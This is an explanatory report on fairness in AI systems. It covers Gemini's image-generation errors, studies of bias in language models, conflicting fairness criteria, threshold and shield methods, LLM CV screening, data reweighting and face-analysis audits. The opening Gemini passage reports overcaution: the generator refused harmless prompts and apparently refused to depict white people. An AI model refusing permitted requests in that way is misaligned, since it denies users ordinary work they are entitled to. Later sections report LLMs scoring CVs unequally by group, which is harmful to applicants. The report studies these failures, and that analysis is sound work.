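In February 2024 Google added an image generator to its chatbot, Gemini. The generator soon produced what Gizmodo (2024) described as Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and it appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google paused image generation of people on February 22, about three weeks after the launch, and published an explanation the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

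Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave the explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that the feature used Imagen 2, a Google model, and that Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent and sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce only one ethnicity.

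Raghavan identified two errors. The tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as particular historical settings. The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and was refusing harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive. A request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should have produced an image matching that description.

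One would expect these historical errors from a rule that adds variety whenever a prompt does not mention race. Such a rule treats "someone walking a dog", where any race would do, the same as "a German soldier in 1943", where the setting already makes some answers far more likely. Raghavan does not explain whether "tuned" meant changing the model's weights, rewriting users' prompts or both, so outsiders can't tell which remedy failed.

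Google withdrew only Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. In a note to staff, chief executive Sundar Pichai called the biased responses "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes and more testing, according to Michigan Public (2024). In August, Google's *New in Gemini* announced a new model, Imagen 3, and said pictures of people would return gradually, first for paying subscribers using English. The feature still would not produce photorealistic, identifiable individuals or depictions of minors. Google mentioned technical improvements, better evaluation sets and attempts to provoke failures before launch, but did not explain what determined when the new system varied the people it showed.

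### Recognising relevant differences

Language models make similar mistakes in text. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude wrongly said US military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. The paper calls the ability to recognise such differences "difference awareness" and argues that most fairness tests discourage it. Of the 37 earlier tests it reviewed, 32 rewarded models for treating groups identically.

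Wang and colleagues divide questions about groups into three forms. Descriptive questions are about facts, such as which groups are over-represented in an occupation. Normative questions are about what ought to happen, so the answer depends on values that the test's designers should state. Correlation questions test for associations without specifying whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. One might compare how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", for example. Wang and colleagues left correlation questions out of their test because those questions have no clear right answer.

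The test has eight scenarios with 2,000 questions each. In every scenario, half the questions call for treating groups differently and half for treating them the same.

| Scenario | Form | What the model must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | Which country has a higher share of a religion |
| Occupation | Descriptive | Which group is over-represented in a job |
| Law | Descriptive | When US law permits or requires different treatment |
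| Asylum | Descriptive | Which religious group has the stronger claim of persecution |
| Assumptions | Normative | Which assumption about a person would do more harm |
| Statements | Normative | Which of two statements about groups is more harmful |
| Affirmative action | Normative | Whether to increase a group's share of a job |
| Cultural appropriation | Normative | Who should avoid a culturally significant practice |

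Wang and colleagues use two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the "different" questions on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness measures whether it draws distinctions only where it should:

contextual awareness = A / (A + D),

where A is the number of "different" questions it gets right and D is the number of "same" questions on which it wrongly picks a group. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 "different" questions right and picks a group on 200 "same" questions. It scores 0.6 and 0.75. If an instruction to be unbiased cuts these numbers to 300 and 50, contextual awareness rises to 0.86 while difference awareness falls to 0.3.

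Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on the older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Wang and colleagues also tried four published debiasing prompts on three larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Once instructed to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. The main exception was asylum, perhaps because the instruction made models less likely to deny asylum to both groups.

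Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences improved difference awareness but also led models to distinguish between groups where they should not. More capable models were better at telling when such distinctions were appropriate but no better at difference awareness, so making models more capable may not solve the problem.

Critics can reasonably reject some of the normative answers, for example on affirmative action. Wang and colleagues let users leave out scenarios whose values they do not share. The descriptive results are harder to dismiss, though the questions are multiple-choice and often specific to the United States, and the tests date from late 2024. Retrieval grounding may help with the descriptive questions, since a model can look up the makeup of an occupation, but it cannot determine which values to apply.

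### Explicit and implicit bias

A model can reject a stereotype when asked about it directly and still follow it in an indirect task. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted a psychological test to measure this. The model receives a shuffled list of words about careers and families and must assign each word a name, such as Ben or Julia. The score is the share of career words given to Ben plus the share of family words given to Julia, minus 1, so an even split scores zero. If Ben gets six of seven career words and Julia gets five of seven family words, the score is 0.57.

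In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) used this test on 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with and without reasoning before the answer.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

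The changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant. The GPT comparison used two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not explain all of that difference. Reasoning did not reduce associations with neutral words that tend to appear in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause". This suggests that reasoning gives some models a chance to recognise and avoid a stereotype, rather than weakening associations in general.

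Fine-tuning meant to make a model safer can strengthen implicit associations. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after such training. Its agreement with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative traits fell from 49.6% to 8.13%. But when it had to pair such words with "black" or "white", it paired the negative ones with "black" 91.4% of the time, up from 64.1% before the training (random choice would give 50%).

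Sun and colleagues traced this to ambiguity. The trained version of a smaller Llama 3 model tended to represent "black" and "white" in these prompts as colours, so the words probably didn't trigger what it had learned about racial bias. Inserting internal activity from a prompt that was clearly about race, which made the model more sensitive to race, reduced the biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%.

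The ambiguity also makes the 91.4% hard to interpret. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained 70B model gave the biased answer only 38.5% of the time. Some of the association may therefore come from phrases in which "black" has a negative meaning unrelated to people. Psychologists have a similar dispute about the human version of the test, which may measure patterns people have absorbed from their surroundings more than their own attitudes. A high score is a reason to examine what a model writes about people, but it does not by itself show that the model will make unequal decisions about them. Because reasoning changes the scores so much in some models, a developer should run the test with the same reasoning setting as the finished product.

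## Group fairness in decisions about people

To find out whether its CV ranking treats older applicants unfairly, the logistics company has to choose a fairness criterion. The same shortlist can be fair under one of the most common criteria and unfair under another.

### Three criteria

In the formulas below, D is 1 if the system shortlists an applicant, Y is 1 if the applicant really is suitable, S is the system's score, and A is the applicant's group.

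Demographic parity means that the system shortlists the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b).

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, regardless of candidates' suitability. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) traces a looser version, the "80% rule", to US employment guidelines of 1978. Under that rule, an employer's selection rate for a protected group should be at least 80% of its rate for the majority. A system that shortlists 15% of one group and 30% of another has a ratio of 0.5, so it fails. The guidelines cover race and sex but not age.

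Equal error rates, also called equalized odds, require the system to treat suitable people alike across groups, and unsuitable people too:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Some researchers require equality only for suitable people (y = 1) and call this equal opportunity. The recruitment assistant failed this criterion when it shortlisted half as many older applicants as equally qualified younger ones.

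Calibration means that a score has the same meaning in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) = s.

If 100 older applicants score 0.7, about 70 should be suitable, and the same should hold for 100 younger applicants. For yes-or-no decisions, the nearest equivalent is equal precision, which means that the same share of shortlisted people are suitable in both groups. Fairness researchers usually call precision the positive predictive value, or PPV.

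### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these quantities are tied together. Suppose a share p of n applicants is suitable. If the system's false-negative rate is FNR, it shortlists p(1 − FNR)n suitable people. For each of them, the shortlist also contains (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable people. Dividing the number of unsuitable people on the shortlist by all (1 − p)n unsuitable applicants gives the false-positive rate:

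FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The table applies this to two groups of 1,000 applicants with the same PPV and the same false-negative rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable but shortlisted | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |
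| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 50% | 20% |

Shortlisted people are equally likely to be suitable in either group, and suitable people have the same chance of an interview in both. But an unsuitable member of group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The company could raise group B's false-positive rate to 20% by shortlisting 120 more of its unsuitable members, but then only half of the people shortlisted from group B would be suitable.

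No remedy can remove this conflict, because the equation follows from the definitions and applies to human recruiters as well as models. If base rates differ, PPV and both error rates can't all be equal unless the system never shortlists an unsuitable person. Demographic parity adds the constraint that the system must shortlist the same share of each group. That share is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, so two groups with different base rates and equal error rates get equal shares only if suitable and unsuitable people have the same chance of being shortlisted, as in a lottery.

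Remedies can still reduce the conflict. If a better model raised the PPV to 95% and cut the false-negative rate to 5% in both groups, the false-positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%, and the gap between them would shrink from 15 percentage points to 3.75.

### Disputed base rates

The best-known argument about these criteria concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A false positive here harms the defendant, who is wrongly rated as high risk. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS made this error nearly twice as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both findings can be true when the groups have different base rates of reoffending, as they did in this data.

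Cofone and Khern-am-nuai question the base rates because the data record rearrests, which depend on the police as well as on the defendant. They cite figures showing that Black people account for 29% of US drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. If the true rates of reoffending were equal, the conflict would disappear. But they also acknowledge that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, so their argument doesn't show that the true rates are equal.

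Another response is to accept the conflict and choose the criterion that fits the decision. When the recruitment assistant overlooks a suitable applicant, that person may miss out on a job, while an unsuitable person on the shortlist takes up perhaps an hour of a recruiter's time. That is a good reason to put equal opportunity ahead of equal false-positive rates. In a criminal court, both errors are grave, and the choice is much harder to defend to the people harmed by the error given lower priority.

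### Before, during or after training

Once a developer has chosen a fairness criterion, it can intervene at three stages. Before training, it can reweight examples, add data, or re-encode each person's record to reveal less about their group. During training, it can penalise the model for unequal errors between groups. After training, it can change how scores become decisions without changing the model.

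In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a simple method for the last stage. It sets a separate score threshold for each group. Suppose 80% of suitable younger applicants score above 0.6, but only 60% of suitable older ones do. If 80% of suitable older applicants score above 0.5, the company can achieve equal opportunity by using 0.6 for younger applicants and 0.5 for older ones.

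Equalising the false-positive rate as well is harder, since one threshold per group usually can't satisfy both conditions. The method may then have to choose at random between two thresholds for some applicants. It may also have to make worse decisions about the group that the model predicts better, because both groups must have the same error rates and the model must be able to achieve those rates for each group.

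Researchers widely assumed that such a simple method could be improved on, and hundreds of papers tried to do so. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested that assumption with 11,000 models. They used five prediction tasks from US census surveys, such as predicting income and health insurance coverage, and one from a medical survey. For each task, they trained 50 versions of each of 20 methods. Four methods were ordinary models, and the other 16 paired a model with a fairness technique that acts before or during training.

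Earlier comparisons had often been unfair in two ways. The competing methods started from models of different quality, and they allowed different gaps in error rates. Cruz and Hardt dealt with the differences in quality by "unprocessing" every model, which means resetting its group thresholds to maximise accuracy alone. This reveals how good the underlying scores are. They then took the model with the most accurate scores and chose thresholds for it under a limit r on the gap in error rates:

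|P(D = 1 | A = a, Y = y) − P(D = 1 | A = b, Y = y)| ≤ r, for every pair of groups and both values of y.

Varying r made it possible to compare this one model with each rival at the same level of unfairness. On the census tasks, it matched or beat all 1,000 models trained for each task. Techniques that changed the data before training did poorly. The best techniques that acted during training came closer, but one of them, exponentiated gradient, took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

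Hardt helped to invent the winning method, but the team tuned the competing methods extensively and published its code. The result also agrees with a 2016 theorem that thresholds are nearly optimal if the model's scores are nearly optimal predictions. That condition is plausible for tables of census data. The study did not test images or free text such as CVs. It also measured only equal error rates, so it does not show that thresholds are best for every fairness criterion.

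### Legal limits on separate thresholds

Applying separate thresholds requires data on each person's group at the time of the decision, and the law may forbid using it. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests, or otherwise altering the results, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A CV ranking may or may not count as such a test, but a company that set a lower threshold for women would take a serious legal risk.

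Age is not on that list. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the federal law against age discrimination does not stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones. The logistics company might therefore have more freedom to correct its age gap than a gap between men and women, though state laws can differ.

European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, but the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, process such data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. This permission does not by itself make it lawful to use separate thresholds for different groups.

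A company can sometimes reduce a gap while applying the same rule to everyone. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work by Black and colleagues on "model multiplicity", the finding that many models can be equally accurate on the same task but treat groups differently. The company can train several models, compare their gaps and use the least unequal one for everybody. Many training-time methods also use group membership only during training. The law may therefore discourage a company from using the method that did best in Cruz and Hardt's tests.

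### Predicting cost instead of need

All these methods treat the recorded outcome as the truth. If that outcome is the wrong one to use, the methods can satisfy a fairness criterion and still leave the harm in place. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues documented such a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

US hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to find patients for programmes that offer more help with complex illnesses, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It gave each patient a risk score. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The study covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

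At the threshold for qualifying automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. They made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this share would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had received equal scores.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted the cost of a patient's care in the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Poverty, poorer access to care and distrust of doctors are likely reasons. The score was well calibrated to cost for both groups, so an audit that compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong.

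An output filter that checked individual scores could not have caught this error, because each score was a reasonable estimate of cost. More balanced data would not have helped either, because records of additional Black patients would have shown the same low spending. In Suresh and Guttag's terms, the error came from the measurement function, which measured need by spending.

The remedy was to change what the model predicted. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The team then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the target to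 a combination of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The new target is better but imperfect, because a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. Changing the target also requires a better measure, which health records could supply. The company that wants to replace old ratings of applicants might use later job performance, but it lacks that record for the people it rejected.

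### The dispute over the cost of fairness

Critics argue that fairness constraints make predictions less accurate and that the resulting errors harm people. In criminal justice, they fear that courts will release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the accuracy of these predictions is often measured against the wrong outcome.

They trained a standard model on the COMPAS data and then a series of models with steadily smaller gaps between groups. In the model closest to demographic parity, accuracy fell by 30.93% for Black people and by 4.51% for everyone else. The next table compares the errors of the two extreme models, using arrests over the following two years as the ground truth.

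| Error | Standard model | Model closest to parity |
|---|---|---|
| Black people wrongly rated high risk | 63 | 2 |
| Other people wrongly rated high risk | 27 | 1 |
| Black people wrongly rated low risk | 107 | 250 |
| Other people wrongly rated low risk | 124 | 171 |

The parity model wrongly rated 87 fewer people as high risk and 190 more as low risk. It therefore achieved parity largely by rating far fewer people in both groups as high risk. Models between the two extremes lost less accuracy, and a court that cared about both kinds of error could choose one of them.

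Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the 190 extra errors do not mean 190 extra dangerous people. COMPAS predicts any new arrest, including for a misdemeanour, while a parole board is mainly concerned with violent crime. Arrests also reflect biased policing. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests accurately must rate them as riskier than they are, and a constraint that lowers those ratings may bring the ratings closer to their actual risk.

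This is a strong objection to treating lost accuracy as a direct measure of extra crime, but it does not show that there would be no extra crime. Some of those 190 people may have committed serious offences, and demographic parity would correct the arrest data exactly only if the groups' true rates of offending were equal. Without data on actual offending, neither side can calculate how much extra crime there would be.

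The same problem affects an earlier study of US mortgage applications that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe. A fairness constraint cut the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4% to 1.5%, and overall accuracy fell by about three percentage points. The number of approved Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals of other applicants rose by 6%. False positives increased by 362%, but the model had learned from lenders' past approvals, so a false positive was someone a lender had turned down. The data do not show whether that person would have repaid the loan.

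In Cruz and Hardt's results, some models trained with fairness techniques were more accurate on new data than ordinary ones. A developer whose existing model is mediocre may therefore be able to narrow the gap in error rates and improve accuracy too. But if the developer already has the best available model and the recorded outcomes are trustworthy, narrowing the gap eventually means losing some accuracy.

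### Filters that keep count

A filter that keeps count of past decisions can detect group unfairness, which an ordinary output filter cannot. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that sits between a model and the final decision. For each applicant, it receives their group, the model's recommendation and the penalty for overruling that recommendation. It also tracks how many people from each group have applied and how many of them the system has accepted.

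Suppose a company wants acceptance rates to differ by no more than 10 percentage points after 100 decisions. After 99, it has accepted 24 of 60 younger applicants (40%) and 11 of 39 older ones (28.2%). If the last applicant is older, accepting her reduces the gap to exactly 10 points. If the last applicant is younger, the gap stays above 10 points whatever the company decides. A filter that acted only on the last decision could therefore fail, so the shield accounts for possible future applicants in earlier decisions.

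It does this by working backwards from the last decision. A final record within the limit has a cost of zero, and one outside it has an infinite cost. The expected cost v at any earlier point is

v = average over possible next applicants of min(v if the shield agrees, v if it overrules + c),

where c is the cost of overruling the model. Because the shield always picks the cheaper option, it never enters a position from which it might miss the limit. It needs only the counts rather than the full history, which keeps the calculation manageable.

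Cano and colleagues tested shields on four public datasets covering income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing. Without a shield, models broke the limit on demographic parity in 44% of cases and the limit on equal opportunity in 65%. With a shield, they never broke either limit at the chosen endpoint. When the shield had to meet the limit only at that endpoint, enforcing demographic parity within 10 points reduced accuracy by less than 9%. Enforcing equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more, by 52% to 60% on the German credit data.

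*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a newer, gentler version that randomly overrules decisions that would widen the gap, with a probability that grows with the gap. If the probability is the square of the gap, for example, it is 1% at a gap of 0.1 and 25% at a gap of 0.5. The table shows average results after 500 decisions.

| Shield | Remaining gap in acceptance rates | Decisions overruled |
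|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Older shield, same plan each period | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Older shield, new plan each period | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The comparison favours the energy shield because the team gave it a long-term target of 0.075 and the older shields only a limit of 0.15. The shield that intervened least did what its settings required.

These results disprove the general claim that filters cannot repair group unfairness. A filter can enforce a chosen fairness criterion if it has access to each person's group and a record of past decisions, and can change new ones. Such a filter is much closer to setting separate thresholds for each group than to a toxicity filter, and it is subject to the same legal limits as separate thresholds.

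Shields also correct totals rather than individual wrongs. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the method, gives the example of a system that accepts 50% of group A and 35% of group B in one period. A shield could then allow rates of 50% for A and 72% for B in the next. This improves the overall figures but does nothing for the people the system wrongly rejected in the first period. With an energy shield, two equally qualified applicants may also receive different answers by chance.

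A shield that enforces equal opportunity faces a further obstacle, because it requires data after each decision on whether the person was suitable. Public datasets include this for everyone, but an employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. A shield on the health-care algorithm would have needed a measure of illness to enforce the right criterion, and with that measure the hospital could have predicted illness directly.

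### Rules that send cases to a person

Another kind of filter looks for individual discrimination, in which changing only a person's protected characteristic changes the decision. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Remi that finds such cases in advance. Remi copies each record with a different ethnicity, sex or age, adjusts anything that depends on that characteristic, and runs both versions through the system. It then trains a decision tree to describe the kinds of records for which the two results differ. When a new case fits one of those descriptions, the system withholds its decision and sends the case to a person.

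One test used a small hiring program that considered only college rank and years of experience, but in the simulated population, ethnicity affected which college people attended. Changing ethnicity reversed the decision for 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants. One of Remi's rules covered 301 of them, all of whom had attended mid-ranked colleges and had about 12 to 15 years of experience. With the rules in place, only two unfair automatic decisions remained.

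Remi also flagged 2,670 applicants whom the program had treated fairly, so more than half of the cases sent for review did not need it. On neural networks trained with census data, Remi removed 42% to 56% of the unfair cases found by one testing tool, and more of those found by two others. Akash and colleagues count a case as resolved once the program no longer decides it, but they did not test whether human reviewers would decide those cases more fairly. A system can also pass this test yet accept very different shares of two groups if the groups differ in qualifications that the test leaves unchanged.

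### Language models as recruiters

Most of the methods above assume a model that reads a table and returns a score. Companies now also ask general-purpose language models to judge CVs, and the bias in these models is less predictable. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025), five models scored about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cut-off, these differences changed the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

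In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that an instruction to avoid bias removed most differences between groups in simple hiring tests. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones.

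The two studies used different models and tasks, so they do not contradict each other. But together they show that it is dangerous to correct a model for the bias one expects. A company that raised Black applicants' scores because of the first study could widen a gap of the kind found in the second. Age may matter too. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that ChatGPT portrayed women as younger and less experienced in the CVs it wrote, and rated older men's CVs more highly.

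Karvonen and Marks also found the directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to race and gender, and tested neutralising them while it read each CV. This usually reduced the difference in interview rates to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%, with little loss of general ability. Nobody has to record an applicant's group, which may make the method easier to defend legally than separate thresholds. However, it requires access to the model's internal activity, and other clues to a person's background can still affect the model if they lie along directions that nobody has looked for.

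All of these models are now several releases old, so their exact figures are weak evidence about current models. The testing method is still useful, and a company needs no special access to apply it. The logistics company could submit the same CVs twice, changing only the graduation dates, and use its real job description and instructions, because a model that passes with a bare prompt may fail with the company's own.

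## Data rebalancing and its limits

If the paired CVs get different scores, the ranking model may have learned the difference from past hiring decisions. Data rebalancing can help when the training data contain too few examples of a group or a misleading link between a group and a label. It can't correct a wrong label or supply information that nobody recorded.

### Weighting and resampling

Suppose the logistics company trains its ranking on 100 past applicants, 60 men and 40 women, and that it hired 40 of the men and 10 of the women. A model trained on these records can learn to favour men. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, weaken this link by giving each record the weight

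weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. In a dataset where women are 40% of applicants and the company hired half of all applicants, hired women would be 20% of the records if sex and hiring were unrelated. If they are only 10%, each gets a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2.

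| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Rejected men | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Hired women | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Rejected women | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |

The weights bring the hiring rate to 50% for both sexes. Men still account for 60% of the total weight, the overall hiring rate is still 50%, and every CV and label stays the same. If recruiters rejected a good candidate because she was a woman, the model still learns from her record that people like her are unsuitable, though the record has less weight.

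If a training program can't use weights, a developer can duplicate some records and drop others until each of the four categories reaches its weighted size. Kamiran and Calders also tried duplicating and dropping borderline records first, on the assumption that discrimination affects close decisions most. They tested this on US census data by predicting who earned more than $50,000. An ordinary decision tree's rate of high-income predictions was 16.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Borderline resampling reduced this gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

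Deleting the column that recorded sex did not help, because other columns, such as whether someone was a husband or a wife, reveal the same information. The gap was 16.7 points after the deletion.

These methods aim at demographic parity, so they may not suit a company that wants equal error rates. When Cruz and Hardt compared methods on that criterion, techniques that changed the data before training did poorly.

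### When more data helps

Weighting reuses the records a company already has, while collecting new ones costs money and may not help. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to predict whether it will. They divide a model's error for each group into noise (N), bias (B) and variance (V), so the gap between groups a and b is

gap = |(Nₐ − N_b) + (Bₐ − B_b) + (Vₐ − V_b)|.

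"Bias" has a statistical meaning here and does not imply prejudice.

| Part of the error | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | The model depends too much on which records happened to be in its training set | More records, especially from the group with the larger error |
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit the pattern in one of the groups | A more flexible model |
| Noise | The recorded information does not determine the outcome | Additional or better measurements |

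A learning curve, which shows how error falls as the training set grows, helps to separate variance from the other two. Chen and colleagues describe it as

error = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of records from the group. The first term shrinks as n grows, but δ, which contains the noise and any lasting bias, does not. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.5 and δ is 5% for both age groups. With 10,000 records of younger applicants and 100 of older ones, the error is 6% for younger applicants and 15% for older ones. Increasing the older group to 2,500 records reduces its error to 7%. If δ were 12% for older applicants, the same effort would leave their error at 14%, and no amount of similar data could bring it below 12%.

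Chen and colleagues found both situations in the census income data. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men's and women's false-negative rates fell by 40%. Judging by their curves, gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and 8 in false positives would remain even with unlimited data. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. The recorded information may explain male managers' pay better than female managers', so Chen and colleagues suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories.

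A group's share of the data is a poor guide to a model's error for that group. When a model predicted deaths in intensive care from doctors' and nurses' notes, Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they were 3.4% of the sample and white patients were 70.8%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. By contrast, when a model predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, Chen and colleagues estimated that adding more reviews of books by women might eliminate the gap in error between male and female authors.

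A company can estimate variance by training its model repeatedly on different samples of its data. Separating noise from bias is harder because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, it requires comparing the model with the best possible classifier, which is usually unknown. So the company may have to try a more flexible model or a new measurement and see whether the gap narrows. The method also takes the labels as given, so it can't reveal prejudiced ratings or a wrong prediction target.

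### Face analysis after the Gender Shades audit

Some of the largest improvements for an under-represented group came after an audit of face analysis software. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial products that classify faces as male or female. The products' error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In two face datasets, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a shortage of training data for darker-skinned people was a plausible cause of the gap.

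Microsoft, IBM and Face++ all released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results. In August 2018 auditors repeated the test on the same photographs and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the highest error rate minus the lowest among four groups defined by sex and skin type.

| Company | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 |
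|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | – | 31.4 points | – | 8.7% |
| Kairos | – | 22.5 points | – | 6.6% |

The gaps narrowed because the products got better at classifying the faces they had handled worst. Errors on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and this did not require higher error rates for any other group.

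Because the photographs had not changed, the improvement shows that they contained enough information to classify most of the faces correctly. In Chen and colleagues' terms, noise could not have been the main problem. Variance and bias are harder to tell apart because, although IBM and Microsoft emphasised better training data in their announcements, they did not disclose exactly what they had added or how else they had changed their models.

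It is also uncertain how much of the improvement the audit caused. Amazon and Kairos had much larger gaps than Microsoft and Face++ in 2018, which is consistent with public pressure having worked, but nobody had measured their products in 2017. Error rates also depend on how they are measured. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the auditors found 16.97%. IBM had counted only results where its product was more than 99% confident.

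Success at classifying sex did not solve the problem for face recognition, which checks whether two pictures show the same person. In 2019 NIST tested 189 recognition algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Collecting more faces can also harm the people pictured. IBM built a more diverse face recognition dataset from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this use.

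### A filter that removed more women than men

Removing harmful material from training data can make the remaining data less balanced. Before training its image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company checked the effect by training two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the original images and one on the filtered set. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

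The captions showed the same shift. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original images may have shown women in more sexualised contexts, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave the same two explanations. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of those images broke no rule, because OpenAI had set the filter to miss as little as possible.

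OpenAI corrected the shift by weighting the remaining images. Its post gives the example of a dataset of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining images show cats, but counting each dog image twice restores the balance.

Real pictures do not come in such neat categories, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered set. Each picture's weight was

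weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture).

A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set therefore got a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept this classifier weak so that it would pick up broad categories of picture rather than reproduce the filter's exact decisions.

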